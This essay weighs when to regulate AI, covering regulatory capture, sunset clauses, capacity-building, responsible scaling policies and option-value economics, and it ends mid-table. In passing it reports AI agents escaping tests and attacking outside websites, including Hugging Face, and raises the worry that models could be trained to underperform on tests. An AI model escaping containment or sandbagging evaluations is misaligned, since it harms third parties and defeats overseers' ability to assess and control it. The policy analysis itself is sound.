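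A rule can also spread beyond the place that made it. In 1975, California adopted a test that required the filling in upholstered furniture to resist a small open flame. Manufacturers met it with flame-retardant chemicals, and the test became in effect a national standard because it was simpler to sell the same sofa everywhere. The chemicals' harm to health became clear only later, and California kept the test until 2013, when it adopted one that manufacturers could pass without the chemicals. Something similar could happen with AI, because a developer that changes a model to satisfy one large state will probably sell the changed model in the others too.

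Bostrom worries that legislators might approve a brief pause and then keep extending it until it amounted to a permanent ban. He compares this to a swimmer who fully intends to get into cold water but keeps deciding to wait a little longer. The decision-makers could also be neither very old nor very sick, and so lose little by waiting. By the time they did stand to lose, younger, healthier people might have replaced them.

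Dickinson and Frazier suggest three remedies for a legislature that insists on acting. A sunset clause makes a law expire unless legislators renew it. A sunrise clause delays a law until some condition is met, such as the agency having staff who can judge the reports it will receive. A mandatory review checks whether the law reduced the harm it was meant to address. They doubt that politicians will use these tools, because voters reward visible action more than patient revision.

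Advocates of urgency can point out that well-funded opponents have so far found early AI rules fairly easy to undo. President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety in January 2025, and the EU postponed some of its main AI rules before they took effect. But an executive order is much easier to revoke than a statute, and a law that companies have followed for ten years may be harder to remove than one they have just begun to follow.

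### Regulatory capture

Officials who know less about AI than the companies do will have to ask those companies what is feasible. The resulting standards will tend to resemble what the largest companies already do. Much of the cost of compliance is also the same for firms of any size. A $2 million set of safety documents costs 0.02 percent of a year's revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, and 20 percent for one that earns $10 million. Some smaller rivals give up, and the remaining companies have more influence over the next set of standards.

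This suspicion shaped the American debate in September 2026, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked that antitrust law allow rival developers to coordinate a slower pace. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection and competition law. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports him saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. He did not name Anthropic and stressed that he was giving a personal opinion. The administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

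An outsider would find it hard to tell an honest safety agreement from a cartel, since in both cases competitors agree to hold back their products. But a duty to report incidents gives companies much less to exploit than an antitrust exemption does. Supporters of urgency can also exempt small firms and write simple rules that leave officials little discretion. They can add that unregulated companies lobby governments too.

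Some gradualist proposals are open to industry capture. Edesess admits that his consortium might ask for regulation that suited its own members, but thinks the people who know the industry best are most likely to know which rules would work. He may be right about their knowledge, but the companies would be writing their own standards from the start, so they could serve their own interests without capturing a regulator.

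### False assurance

A law may require reports that nobody in government can judge. Companies then learn what a satisfactory report looks like and produce one, and writing it takes up the time of people who could have been testing models. The agency files the report, and the public assumes someone has dealt with the risk. Bostrom calls the result "safety theater" and warns that box-ticking can crowd out work that reduces risk.

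In *Is AI Moving Too Fast or Is Regulation?*, an early 2025 column in The Dispatch, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute gives the example of a draft Texas bill. It required developers to write reports on "high-risk" systems, and firms that used them to write an impact assessment for each separate use. Rinehart quotes Ball's point that these documents would need updating after every substantial modification, and that developers modify the leading language models almost monthly. Dickinson and Frazier see a precedent in the environmental impact statements that US agencies must prepare for major projects. An average statement may cost between $250,000 and $2 million, and government auditors found little information on whether the process is worth it.

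False assurance can put people in more danger. Suppose, as an invented example, that an audit cuts the chance of an accident at each site using a system by a tenth, but the certificate doubles the number of hospitals and power companies that rely on the system. The expected number of accidents rises by 80 percent (2 × 0.9 = 1.8). A better audit or more cautious buyers would reverse the result.

Those who favor urgency have two good answers. Texas legislators dropped most of these duties on private companies before they passed the bill, so they corrected the mistake through the ordinary legislative process. And a written safety plan is useful even if no official fully understands it, because a court, a journalist or a whistleblower can later compare it with what the company did. The second answer works for a public document but is less convincing for a certificate meant to assure customers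 that a system is safe.

### Lost credibility

Advocates of early rules have to describe dangers that have not yet appeared. They usually hedge, but the hedges tend to get lost in short meetings and press reports, and officials remember the frightening scenario. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, thinks this happened with warnings about AI and engineered diseases, leaving some decision-makers with more urgency than the facts justified. When studies then suggested that the models of the time posed limited biological risk, the advocates who had stressed that risk lost credibility.

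Bostrom lists two ways that calls for caution could lose credibility. A pause could come too early and look pointless, so that people refuse to pause again when it would help. Or governments could ignore the warnings, no catastrophe would follow, and those who gave them would look foolish.

The problem affects even forecasters who get the odds right. If the chance of disaster is 10 percent each year, the chance that nothing happens for five years is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent, so an accurate warning is more likely than not to look like a false alarm. Paul Christiano estimates a 10 percent risk of AI takeover in the next year. If he is right, there is a 90 percent chance that critics will be able to mock him for the estimate when the year ends.

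Supporters of urgency can reply that any early warning runs this risk, and that a forecast delayed until it is certain to be right comes too late to be useful. Recent events also support them. For years, researchers had warned that AI agents might act against instructions and escape their tests. In 2026 developers disclosed that agents had reached the internet and attacked outside websites, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). American officials responded despite any earlier false alarms about biology, although the president was still calling the risks a hoax in September. Leicht himself says his argument is weaker if AI becomes dangerous in sudden jumps, without smaller accidents first.

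### Political backlash

A law against future risks imposes burdens now, while its benefits come later, if at all. Leicht calls this a recipe for unpopular policy. Companies notice the paperwork at once, but nobody can point to a disaster the law prevented. The people who bear the burdens organise, and they stay organised whether the bill passes or fails.

Leicht thought SB 1047 had done this in California. Academics who favour open models and many newer companies kept up most of their opposition even after the bill's sponsors made real concessions. These opponents now knew one another and knew which attacks worked, so he expected them to be more effective next time. The bill's advocates had also gained awkward allies, such as the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, whose support made it easy to portray the bill as an attempt to slow down AI in general.

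Bostrom describes worse possibilities. AI companies and prominent researchers could unite to play down the dangers, and safety specialists would lose funding and influence. Attitudes could become so polarised that institutions could no longer pass careful, adaptable rules. A few campaigners might turn to violence. But he notes that a failed campaign for a pause could do some good, for example if governments paid for more safety research as a more acceptable alternative to a pause.

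Events after SB 1047 only partly support Leicht's prediction. California passed SB 53 the following year with Ball's backing, and the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. So the failure of an ambitious bill did not prevent a narrower one, and may even have made it look reasonable. But Trump's order against state AI laws followed within months, and Congress has still passed no general safety law. Nobody can say how much of that resistance was a reaction to SB 1047.

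### Wasted effort and added danger

Katja Grace's claim that bad rules mostly just slow things down is plausible for some of these mechanisms and doubtful for others.

| Mechanism | Usual cost | How it could make AI more dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Misspecified rule | Expense without protection | Developers move to methods that the rule does not count and outsiders find harder to monitor |
| Lock-in | Outdated duties | The old law prevents a better one |
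| Regulatory capture | Fewer competitors, higher prices | The regulator approves whatever the largest companies want to release |
| False assurance | Wasted staff time | Customers trust a system with more than they should |
| Lost credibility | Embarrassed advocates | Officials ignore a later warning that is correct |
| Political backlash | A failed bill | Safety researchers lose money and influence |

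A rule that only wastes effort prevents almost none of the loss, so *e* is close to zero, while a rule that increases the danger makes *e* negative.

False assurance and lost credibility seem the most likely to have this effect, because they change how careful people are. Misspecification and lock-in will more often just cost money. The main exception is a weak national law that bars states from passing stronger ones. This ranking rests on reasoning about incentives and a handful of cases from other fields. If it is roughly right, gradualists have more reason to fear official certificates of safety than badly set thresholds.

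### Existing law as the first line

Dickinson and Frazier would deal with harm caused by AI mainly through the common law, the body of rules that judges develop case by case, rather than through new statutes. If a chatbot defames someone, a court can ask whether the company was at fault in publishing a damaging falsehood, whether or not a human wrote it. If an autonomous machine injures someone, a court can ask whether the design was defective or the operator careless. Lawsuits also reveal facts about failures that no legislature could have predicted. Rinehart makes a similar argument about discrimination, noting that US authorities had already acted against Meta over housing advertisements and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over its use of algorithms without any AI-specific statute.

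The idea has supporters on the left too. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, argued in an opinion article that plenty of existing laws can check the AI giants. She discussed it with NPR in *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI* (Aslam, Jarenwattananon and Summers, 2026). But she wants officials to use those laws aggressively, which not every gradualist supports.

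The FTC's inquiries into AI developers are the best current test of the gradualist case. The agency opened its investigation in the summer of 2026, and in mid-October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic told investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

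This partly supports the gradualists, because a regulator used its existing powers to demand internal safety records from two leading developers within months, while Congress was still debating a bill. The threat of legal action may also influence how companies build their models before any court rules.

But the FTC's authority covers unfair or deceptive practices that harm consumers, and it doesn't clearly cover the incidents that alarmed people. In some of them, models that no customer had bought attacked third parties' websites. The agency can call a practice unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. A court might accept that argument for an escaped AI agent, but the subpoenas won't settle the question because they only gather evidence. Deception is easier to prove if a company has made false promises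 about safety, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to advise their clients to promise less.

Existing law also gives its enforcers a lot of discretion. Anthropic warned investors to expect disproportionate government scrutiny, and by late October it was the only company whose executives the FTC had confirmed it wanted to question. FTC Chairman Ferguson had told senators in April that his agency should not "become the general all-purpose AI regulator" (Hughes, 2026, *US FTC shouldn’t be lead AI enforcer, Chairman Ferguson says*).

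Supporters of urgency have a more basic objection: courts mostly act after someone has been hurt. Compensation works tolerably for a defamed politician or a crashed car, but it can't work for a disaster that costs more than the company responsible is worth, or that leaves nobody to sue. Dickinson and Frazier accept that new, systemic risks may call for narrow and temporary statutes on top of the common law, though they don't say how legislators would recognise such a risk in time.

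The Trump administration soon went beyond existing law. The week before the FTC sent its subpoenas, a presidential task force that Ferguson co-chairs announced that all AI companies must report incidents immediately and fix them, Curi reported. Incident reporting is one of the few duties that Leicht, Ball and the moderate advocates of urgency all support, but the administration announced it without a statute defining an incident or setting a penalty for hiding one.

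## The case for building government capacity first

A duty to report incidents does little good if no official can tell a serious report from a trivial one. *Radical Optionality*, by Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock (2026), argues that governments should hire people who can tell the difference, and give those people information and flexible legal powers, before deciding how strictly to regulate AI. Winter and Bullock work at the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation. Their strategy starts from four assumptions.

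1. There is a real possibility that someone will develop transformative AI, which changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, or how best to manage them.
3. A technology that important, with both civilian and military uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
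4. Governments need years to build the institutions for this, so they cannot wait until the technology exists.

The case depends most on the fourth assumption. Winter and Bullock argue that recruiting scarce experts, setting up secure ways to test models and share secrets, and drafting powers that are both flexible and lawful all take years. A government that starts only when the dangers are unmistakable will probably be too late for a proportionate response, and may then regulate harshly, incompetently or both. They give few figures for how long this work takes. Britain set up an AI task force in 2023, and the institute that grew out of it was testing leading companies' models within about a year, so a determined government can move faster than they suggest. But the companies gave access voluntarily, and a government that wanted to compel it would also need a statute.

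### Public money and private innovation

The strategy is radical mainly in the resources it calls for. Winter and Bullock would have governments spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on keeping their options open. They think a measure can be worthwhile even if it has a 95 percent chance of achieving nothing.

Suppose a government spends $10 billion on a testing agency. In the 5 percent of cases where the agency helps, it cuts the chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe by one percentage point. The expected benefit is

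0.05 × 0.01 × $100 trillion = $50 billion,

or five times the cost. If the agency cut the chance by only a hundredth of a point, the benefit would be $500 million and the money would be badly spent. So the stakes can justify a very large budget, but someone still has to ask how much good each measure would do.

The same arithmetic would seem to justify a safety rule that cost AI companies $10 billion and did as much good. Winter and Bullock resist this because they think losing innovation can lead to deaths. In their view, powerful AI might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war, and limits in democracies would leave authoritarian states free to continue. They also rely on a rough historical rule that new technologies have usually benefited society. Anyone who thinks faster progress makes a catastrophe more likely would see some slowing as a benefit, and would have little reason to accept such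 high public spending while sparing the industry similar costs.

### What governments would build

Winter and Bullock first discuss how governments get information about AI companies. Transparency rules, such as those in California and New York, require companies to publish documents that outsiders can check, while reporting rules require them to give more sensitive details to an agency in confidence. The Biden administration proposed a reporting rule covering safety tests and the security of models, but the government abandoned it after President Trump revoked the order it was based on. Winter and Bullock describe the burden as about five companies each sending an email every few months. This leaves out the work of producing the emails' contents, though leading companies run many of these tests anyway.

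Employees may know about a danger that no required report mentions. California's SB 53 protects employees who disclose catastrophic risks, but only if their job is to assess or manage those risks. Other whistleblower laws mostly cover reports that a company has broken the law, and a company can endanger the public without breaking it. For example, a company could probably have legally released a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos without warning. Winter and Bullock therefore support a bipartisan bill from Senator Chuck Grassley that would protect people who tell the government about "substantial and specific" dangers.

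They also want agencies, rather than legislatures, to define which models a law covers. SB 1047's $100 million cost threshold would have gone out of date quickly. Within months of the legislature passing the bill, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. California would have needed a new bill to change the threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) likewise recommended thresholds that officials can easily update. American agencies can act faster than Congress, but they are still slow. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) explains that they must normally publish a proposed rule for comment, and that the White House reviews significant rules.

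Officials also need to examine models directly. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has about a tenth of the funding of its British counterpart. Winter and Bullock want Congress to give the US center a legal basis and more money. They also suggest a reserve corps of private experts whom the government could call on in an emergency.

Finally, Winter and Bullock want better protection for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A government cannot control how people use a model if a foreign state has stolen a copy. They would have officials write detailed security standards and make compliance a condition of federal grants and contracts.

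### The one-chance fallacy

Viktor Mayer-Schönberger of Oxford and Urs Gasser of the Technical University of Munich argue in *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, published in The Regulatory Review in February 2026, that people can change rules once they understand a problem better. Much of the dispute about timing assumes that a government must get its rules right at the first attempt, which they call a fallacy. They therefore reject the choice between passing bad rules now and losing the chance to govern AI, and they regard revision as a normal part of regulating anything that keeps changing.

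Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser give the example of early steam trains. Officials worried that passengers would run out of oxygen at speeds above 20 miles an hour, and neglected the much greater danger of exploding boilers. A mistake like that does limited harm if officials notice the explosions and turn their attention to boilers. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser also don't think governments should wait until they understand everything.

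They concede that institutions tend toward stability, so rules often persist even when evidence suggests changing them. A gradualist can accept that legislators could amend a bad law and still doubt that they will. The argument also applies only to rules. A government that can revise a statute later may still have only one chance to prevent a catastrophe.

### Laws that expire unless legislators renew them

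Dickinson and Frazier's remedies for hasty laws include sunset clauses, under which a law expires unless its supporters win a new vote, so opponents no longer have to win a vote to repeal it. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) recommends such clauses as automatic triggers for reassessment, so that obsolete rules do not stay in force simply because no one revisits them.

A sunset clause works better with a mandatory review. A law might expire after five years and require an independent body to report at the end of the fourth year on accidents, compliance costs and whether the law's definitions still fit the technology. Legislators would then have a year to renew, amend or drop the law. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) gives its top mark for adaptability to countries that also tie reviews to specific technological advances. If the law included such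 a provision, a breakthrough in the second year would bring the review forward.

A law with an expiry date can lapse when it should be kept, or be renewed when it should lapse. The US Congress let its 1994 ban on assault weapons lapse after ten years, but kept many surveillance powers from the 2001 Patriot Act that were due to expire at the end of 2005. Whatever one thinks of either law, the outcome depended on politics as well as on evidence about how the law had worked. A useful AI law could also lapse because Congress didn't vote in time, and companies that expected this might put off complying. Legislators could provide for a short automatic extension whenever the review recommends renewal, though this would remove some of the pressure on them to decide.

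### A conditional rule from trigger to penalty

Winter and Bullock favour flexible designs, including conditional rules, which Anton Leicht thinks work badly. OpenAI's handling of its Astra model in August 2026 is an example of a conditional rule in use, although the company was following its own policy, the Preparedness Framework, and no law required it to.

Under the framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for hacking if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Unlike a computing threshold, this definition would not become obsolete as training got cheaper. Legislators could use the same definition as the trigger in a statute, but they would have to specify how many systems count as "many" and how well protected they must be.

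OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) warned on 7 August, based on internal tests and expert assessments, that the company could not rule out a critical level of cyber capability. More than three weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra had reached that level. A standard that applies when a developer cannot rule out a danger takes effect earlier than one that requires proof, but it also catches more harmless models. Suppose 10 of 100 models are dangerous, and the cautious standard flags 9 of those and 18 of the 90 safe ones. Two-thirds of the 27 models it holds back would be harmless, and one dangerous model would still get through. Under a statute, government or independent testers would run the tests, because a developer benefits when its model passes.

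Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's framework required it to slow development of Astra until it had the right safeguards. A statute imposing such a duty would also need to specify how the duty ends, for example when outside testers have failed to get past the safeguards, because a temporary restriction could otherwise become a ban.

OpenAI wrote the framework, ran the test and judged the result. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that by 18 August the company was also rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023. OpenAI told the White House about the delay voluntarily. A law could instead require a developer to notify an agency within, say, three days. Inspectors could then check the safeguards, and a court could fine the developer or order it to stop.

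Such a law would need the expert testers and legal access that Winter and Bullock want governments to acquire first. Without them, officials would have to rely on the company's own claims. But a legislature could pass the law while it was still hiring testers, since companies would bear little of the cost until a model came close to the trigger. Developers might still train models to underperform on a precise test, as Leicht objects. Surprise tests and whistleblowers would reduce this problem but probably not eliminate it.

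### How the voluntary commitments fared

AI companies have been trying conditional rules on themselves since September 2023, when Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy required specified safeguards once a model reached a specified level of ability, and Anthropic committed to pause development if it could not provide them. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026), an analysis for the research organisation GovAI.

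The policy worked fairly well when the safeguards it required were achievable. In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer make a good case that its latest model carried a low risk of helping people make biological or chemical weapons, so it turned on stronger protections, including automatic filters that block dangerous requests and answers. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of such policies before joining Anthropic, thinks the company would not have made the filters so hard to evade without something like the policy. He gives this account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026).

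On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could not show that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. More powerful models were available before longer studies finished. Government action on AI safety had also been slow, and one company alone might not be able to provide the safeguards for later levels. The company cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

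Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that if one careful developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says that declaring a model had crossed the next threshold could have forced Anthropic alone to stop work, which put "an enormous amount of pressure" on staff to find that it had not. He doesn't think staff made unreasonable judgements, but he wanted to remove the temptation.

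Anthropic's new policy keeps the existing protections and requires a public report on risks every three to six months. The company still promises to delay its most capable models if necessary, either when it has a clear lead or when it has strong evidence that all its close competitors have strong safety measures. It can also choose to pause at any other time.

Critics objected more to what Anthropic had led people to believe than to the decision itself. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) credits the company with admitting that it would not keep its promise, but argues that people had relied on that promise and that breaking it makes future cooperation harder. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wrote in the discussion of Karnofsky's post there that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound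 the company. He thinks a company that can change a commitment whenever it likes has not committed itself. Karnofsky replies that the policy always allowed revisions and contained an escape clause for when competitors did not follow similar rules, though he accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it would pause alone.

Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first. They came to prefer an honest policy to a promise Anthropic would probably not have kept, and they value the new reports. But they note that the company still mostly assesses itself, and that others may copy the weaker commitment without the added openness. They also think that if the problem is competition, Anthropic should be pressing harder for regulation. Paul Christiano, an early supporter of these policies, had warned in 2023 in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that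 voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. But in August 2026, after its models escaped a test and broke into parts of the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) also reports that the company's largest planned training runs of one kind remained on hold afterward. Anthropic said the same month that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary.

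Karnofsky had written in February that he did not expect any leading company to slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. OpenAI's pause is only weak evidence against him, since it was short and followed an embarrassing incident. Still, a company can pause briefly without waiting for its rivals. Longer restraint probably needs a rule that binds those rivals too. The leading companies have since signed a joint letter on "pacing the frontier", but officials enforcing a binding rule would face the same ambiguous tests that made Anthropic's policy fail.

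### Too late and too convenient

Supporters of urgent action can point out that Winter and Bullock's list contains no power to order a developer to stop. Winter and Bullock deliberately left out broader emergency powers because a government could use them against its opponents. They cite a dispute in which they believe the US Department of War misused emergency authorities to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation.

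A government that followed their advice might therefore detect a dangerous model and have no clear legal means of stopping it. Congress would have to pass a law during the crisis. Winter and Bullock note how hard that is, since only 27 bills became law in 2023. They use the figure to argue against a broad federal ban on state AI laws, which Congress would be unlikely to replace or reverse, but it is also a reason not to delay granting the power to halt development. A conditional rule could fill part of the gap by granting that power in advance and allowing its use only after a specific finding.

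The strategy may also suit the industry too well. Winter and Bullock report that AI companies accepted the basic idea of the Biden-era reporting rule and that some have asked for audits. This could mean the measures are cheap and sensible, or that they don't restrict the companies much. Bullock discussed concerns about the strategy's convenience for industry in *How to Govern AI When You Can't Predict the Future*, an episode of the Future of Life Institute Podcast.

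Habryka estimates that about 60 percent of the people and money in AI safety moved into work on tests and company commitments, and he thinks more of them could have campaigned for direct limits on computing power. Karnofsky answers that he saw almost no political support for such limits. Neither can show what a different campaign would have achieved, but their disagreement matters to the case for building capacity first because that work competes with other causes for attention, even when the measures are compatible.

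Winter and Bullock respond that people who want a ban or a treaty should still support capacity-building measures, since neither a ban nor a treaty has a realistic chance of becoming law soon. In a later article, Bullock (2026) accepts that this strategy does not go far enough for someone confident that strict rules would do more good than harm, but thinks that person should still prefer it to doing nothing. This argument is persuasive as long as legislators who pass a reporting law do not then treat the problem as solved.

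### Duties that grow

Gradualists have the opposite worry, that an agency with a large staff and budget will need something to do and will treat each new incident as a reason to ask for another form. Bullock raises this objection himself, writing that a government that receives a hammer may start "hallucinating nails". His essay with Winter gives the critics some support, since it describes audits as the next step once reporting duties are in place. An email every few months could become a permanent inspection system without anyone having shown that it was needed.

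Winter and Bullock answer that testing models and hiring experts are hard to abuse, and that elected politicians can supervise the agencies. Bullock adds that if the public suddenly demands regulation, companies may welcome officials who know enough to write a narrow rule. Both replies are reasonable, but they depend on who controls the agency. One reader of Bullock's article argued that a June 2026 Supreme Court ruling, which let the president dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, makes it hard to build an expert staff.

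Legislators could limit the growth by putting a sunset clause on the reporting duties, though Winter and Bullock do not propose this. The agency would then have to show every few years that officials had read and used the reports. If the law lapsed, the staff would be harder to replace than the duties, so a cautious legislature might let the duties expire but keep funding the experts.

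## Which mistake can be undone?

Sunset clauses are useful because they make a bad law easier to undo. Some mistakes about technologies are also much harder to undo than others. Economists have studied choices that are hard to undo since the 1970s, at first in decisions about forests and rivers, and both sides of the AI debate now use their reasoning.

### Option value

Suppose a government could flood a valley to build a dam worth 60 units to society. Left wild, the valley is worth either 100 units or nothing, with equal odds, and biologists will know which in a year. Its average value is 50, so a planner who looks only at averages builds the dam. A planner who waits can build if the valley proves worthless and preserve it otherwise, which gives 60 half the time and 100 the other half, an average of 80. Waiting is therefore worth 20 units more than building at once, minus any losses from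 the year's delay.

Those 20 units are the option value. They exist only because nobody can restore a flooded valley. If the government could remove the dam for free and get the valley back, it could build today and correct any mistake next year.

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this argument about wilderness in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and concluded that efficient policy will generally restrict an activity of this kind to some extent. In the same year, Claude Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* considered whether to cut down public forests for a ring road around Paris. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they don't mind risk. The OECD lists three conditions for this kind of option value: uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to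 learn more. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but that even under these conditions it fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another.

Option value can count for or against regulation. Robert Pindyck's *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (2001) describes two kinds of irreversibility that "work in opposite directions". Firms can't recover the money they spend complying with a policy, which is a reason to wait, but some environmental damage is permanent, which is a reason to act now.

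In Pindyck's example, a policy costing $2 billion would end emissions of 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year. Each ton in the environment does $20 of harm a year, and in ten years that figure will be either $10 or $30, with equal odds. Adopting the policy at once yields a net gain of $500 million, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But waiting ten years and acting only if the harm rises to $30 is better by $87 million. This assumes that 2 percent of the pollutant disappears each year. If only 1 percent does, the damage lasts longer, and acting at once is better by $162 million.

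Pindyck also found that greater uncertainty strengthened the case for waiting. When he changed the possible harms from $10 or $30 to $0 or $40, which leaves the average the same, the advantage of waiting rose from $87 million to $506 million. Waiting gives the government the chance to save $2 billion if the news is good, and it would adopt the policy anyway if the news were bad. Knowing very little about AI is therefore not a sufficient reason to act early. But Pindyck held the average harm constant, while someone who becomes less certain that AI is safe usually also raises their estimate of the average harm. His model also excludes the possibility that a disaster during the ten years would make the later decision pointless.

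### The same theory for and against AI laws

In *The Value of Waiting*, Rinehart (2025) of the American Enterprise Institute uses option value to argue against passing AI bills. He borrows the idea of a real option from finance, where it means a firm's right, but not obligation, to make an investment later. Economists had already asked how this idea relates to option value in environmental economics, as Fisher (1997) explains in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. Rinehart argues that regulators also hold such an option, because they can act now or wait until they know more. He concludes that an assessment of a new rule should count the flexibility regulators would lose by adopting it.

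Rinehart adds that waiting does not leave AI unregulated, since more than 500 US federal regulations, standards and other documents already bear on it. For existential risks, he thinks detection matters more than prevention. That is reasonable if officials would detect the danger while they could still stop it. If they detected it too late, the option to regulate would be worthless. Rinehart does not discuss irreparable harms.

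Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, reach a more cautious conclusion because they treat adopting the technology, rather than the law, as the step that is hard to reverse. For example, they suggest that language models might be impossible to remove from secondary schools even after it became clear that they harmed learning.

1. Every sector of the economy uses an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster.
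2. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous. If so, the disaster arrives at an unknown time.
3. When it arrives, the technology does damage in every sector that uses it. The more powerful the technology, the greater the damage, and some sectors cannot switch back.
4. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming.

A sector should switch once

yearly gain from switching > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × loss if the sector is stuck.

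Here *μ* is the current probability that the technology is disastrous, *λ* is the yearly rate at which the disaster would then arrive, and *η* is the probability that the sector cannot switch back. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *μ* is 10 percent, *λ* is 10 percent a year, *η* is 50 percent and being stuck would mean a loss of 1,000 units. The sector should wait until the gain from switching exceeds 5 units a year. After ten years without a disaster, *μ* falls to about 4 percent, and if the possible loss has not changed, a gain of 2 units a year is enough.

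The best path is therefore gradual adoption, starting in sectors where the technology could do little damage. Under fairly weak assumptions, adoption should speed up only when society is reasonably sure that no disaster is coming. Private firms adopt too quickly if they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxes that differ by sector or, where those are impractical, a ban on using the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough.

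They also find that when the possible damage is large, faster improvement in a technology can justify adopting it more slowly. This is because its power to do damage also grows faster, and because a short delay gives up relatively little when most of the benefits lie far in the future.

Acemoglu and Lensman urge caution in interpreting their conclusions. Their model concerns the use of AI across the economy, so it is little help in assessing the risk that an AI system escapes from a laboratory before anyone has adopted it. It also assumes that society learns about the danger equally fast no matter how little it uses the technology.

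### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes that last assumption. If people discover the harms of AI only by using it, delay also postpones the discovery. This generally favours faster adoption, because the harms show up sooner and people can respond. The case is stronger if they can later stop using the technology. Gans also cites research on medical implants, in which patenting fell by 35 percent after a possible extension of product liability. This is a problem for Rinehart, because a government that keeps its options open leaves companies unsure what it will do. He accepts this, but thinks a badly written law would be worse.

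AI developers learn in both ways. They discovered by running their agents that the agents would attack outside websites, but research on how to control such agents can continue without a more powerful model. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning in a model where a firm decides in each period how far to scale up a technology and can never scale it back down. The firm may know more than the regulator and may care less about harm to everyone else.

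They prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the regulator the best guaranteed result. The limit caps how far the firm can scale in each period, and the cap rises at a rate that depends on what the regulator has learned. The regulator sets the cap where it would stop if it were running the firm itself. If the firm goes slower, it does so because it expects to learn something worth waiting for, and its caution also benefits society. The speed limit is the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never later have reason to replace.

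This is a good argument for a limit that moves with the evidence instead of a fixed ban or unrestricted development. But the regulator has to measure how far a firm has scaled its technology, and counting training operations is too crude for that. The regulator must also be able to keep the limit in place when a powerful industry wants it raised.

### A worked example

A fuller version of the inequality *p* × *e* × *L* > *C* allows a government to act later and counts the cost of a rule that nobody can remove. A government should act now if

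*e* × *p* × *h* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *s* × *K*.

The starting values are purely illustrative.

| Symbol | Meaning | Starting value |
|---|---|---|
| *e* | Share of the harm that the rule prevents | 1 |
| *p* | Chance that the danger is real | 0.1 |
| *h* | Chance that a real danger strikes while the government waits | 0.05 |
| *L* | Loss if it strikes | 1,000 |
| *c* | Immediate cost of the rule | 1 |
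| *s* | Chance that an unneeded rule sticks | 0.5 |
| *K* | Cost if it does | 20 |

The left side, the harm the government can expect to prevent by not waiting, is 1 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 5. The right side is 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 20 = 10, so the government should wait, although small changes to these numbers reverse the answer.

| Case | Expected harm prevented | Expected cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
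| Starting values | 5 | 10 | Wait |
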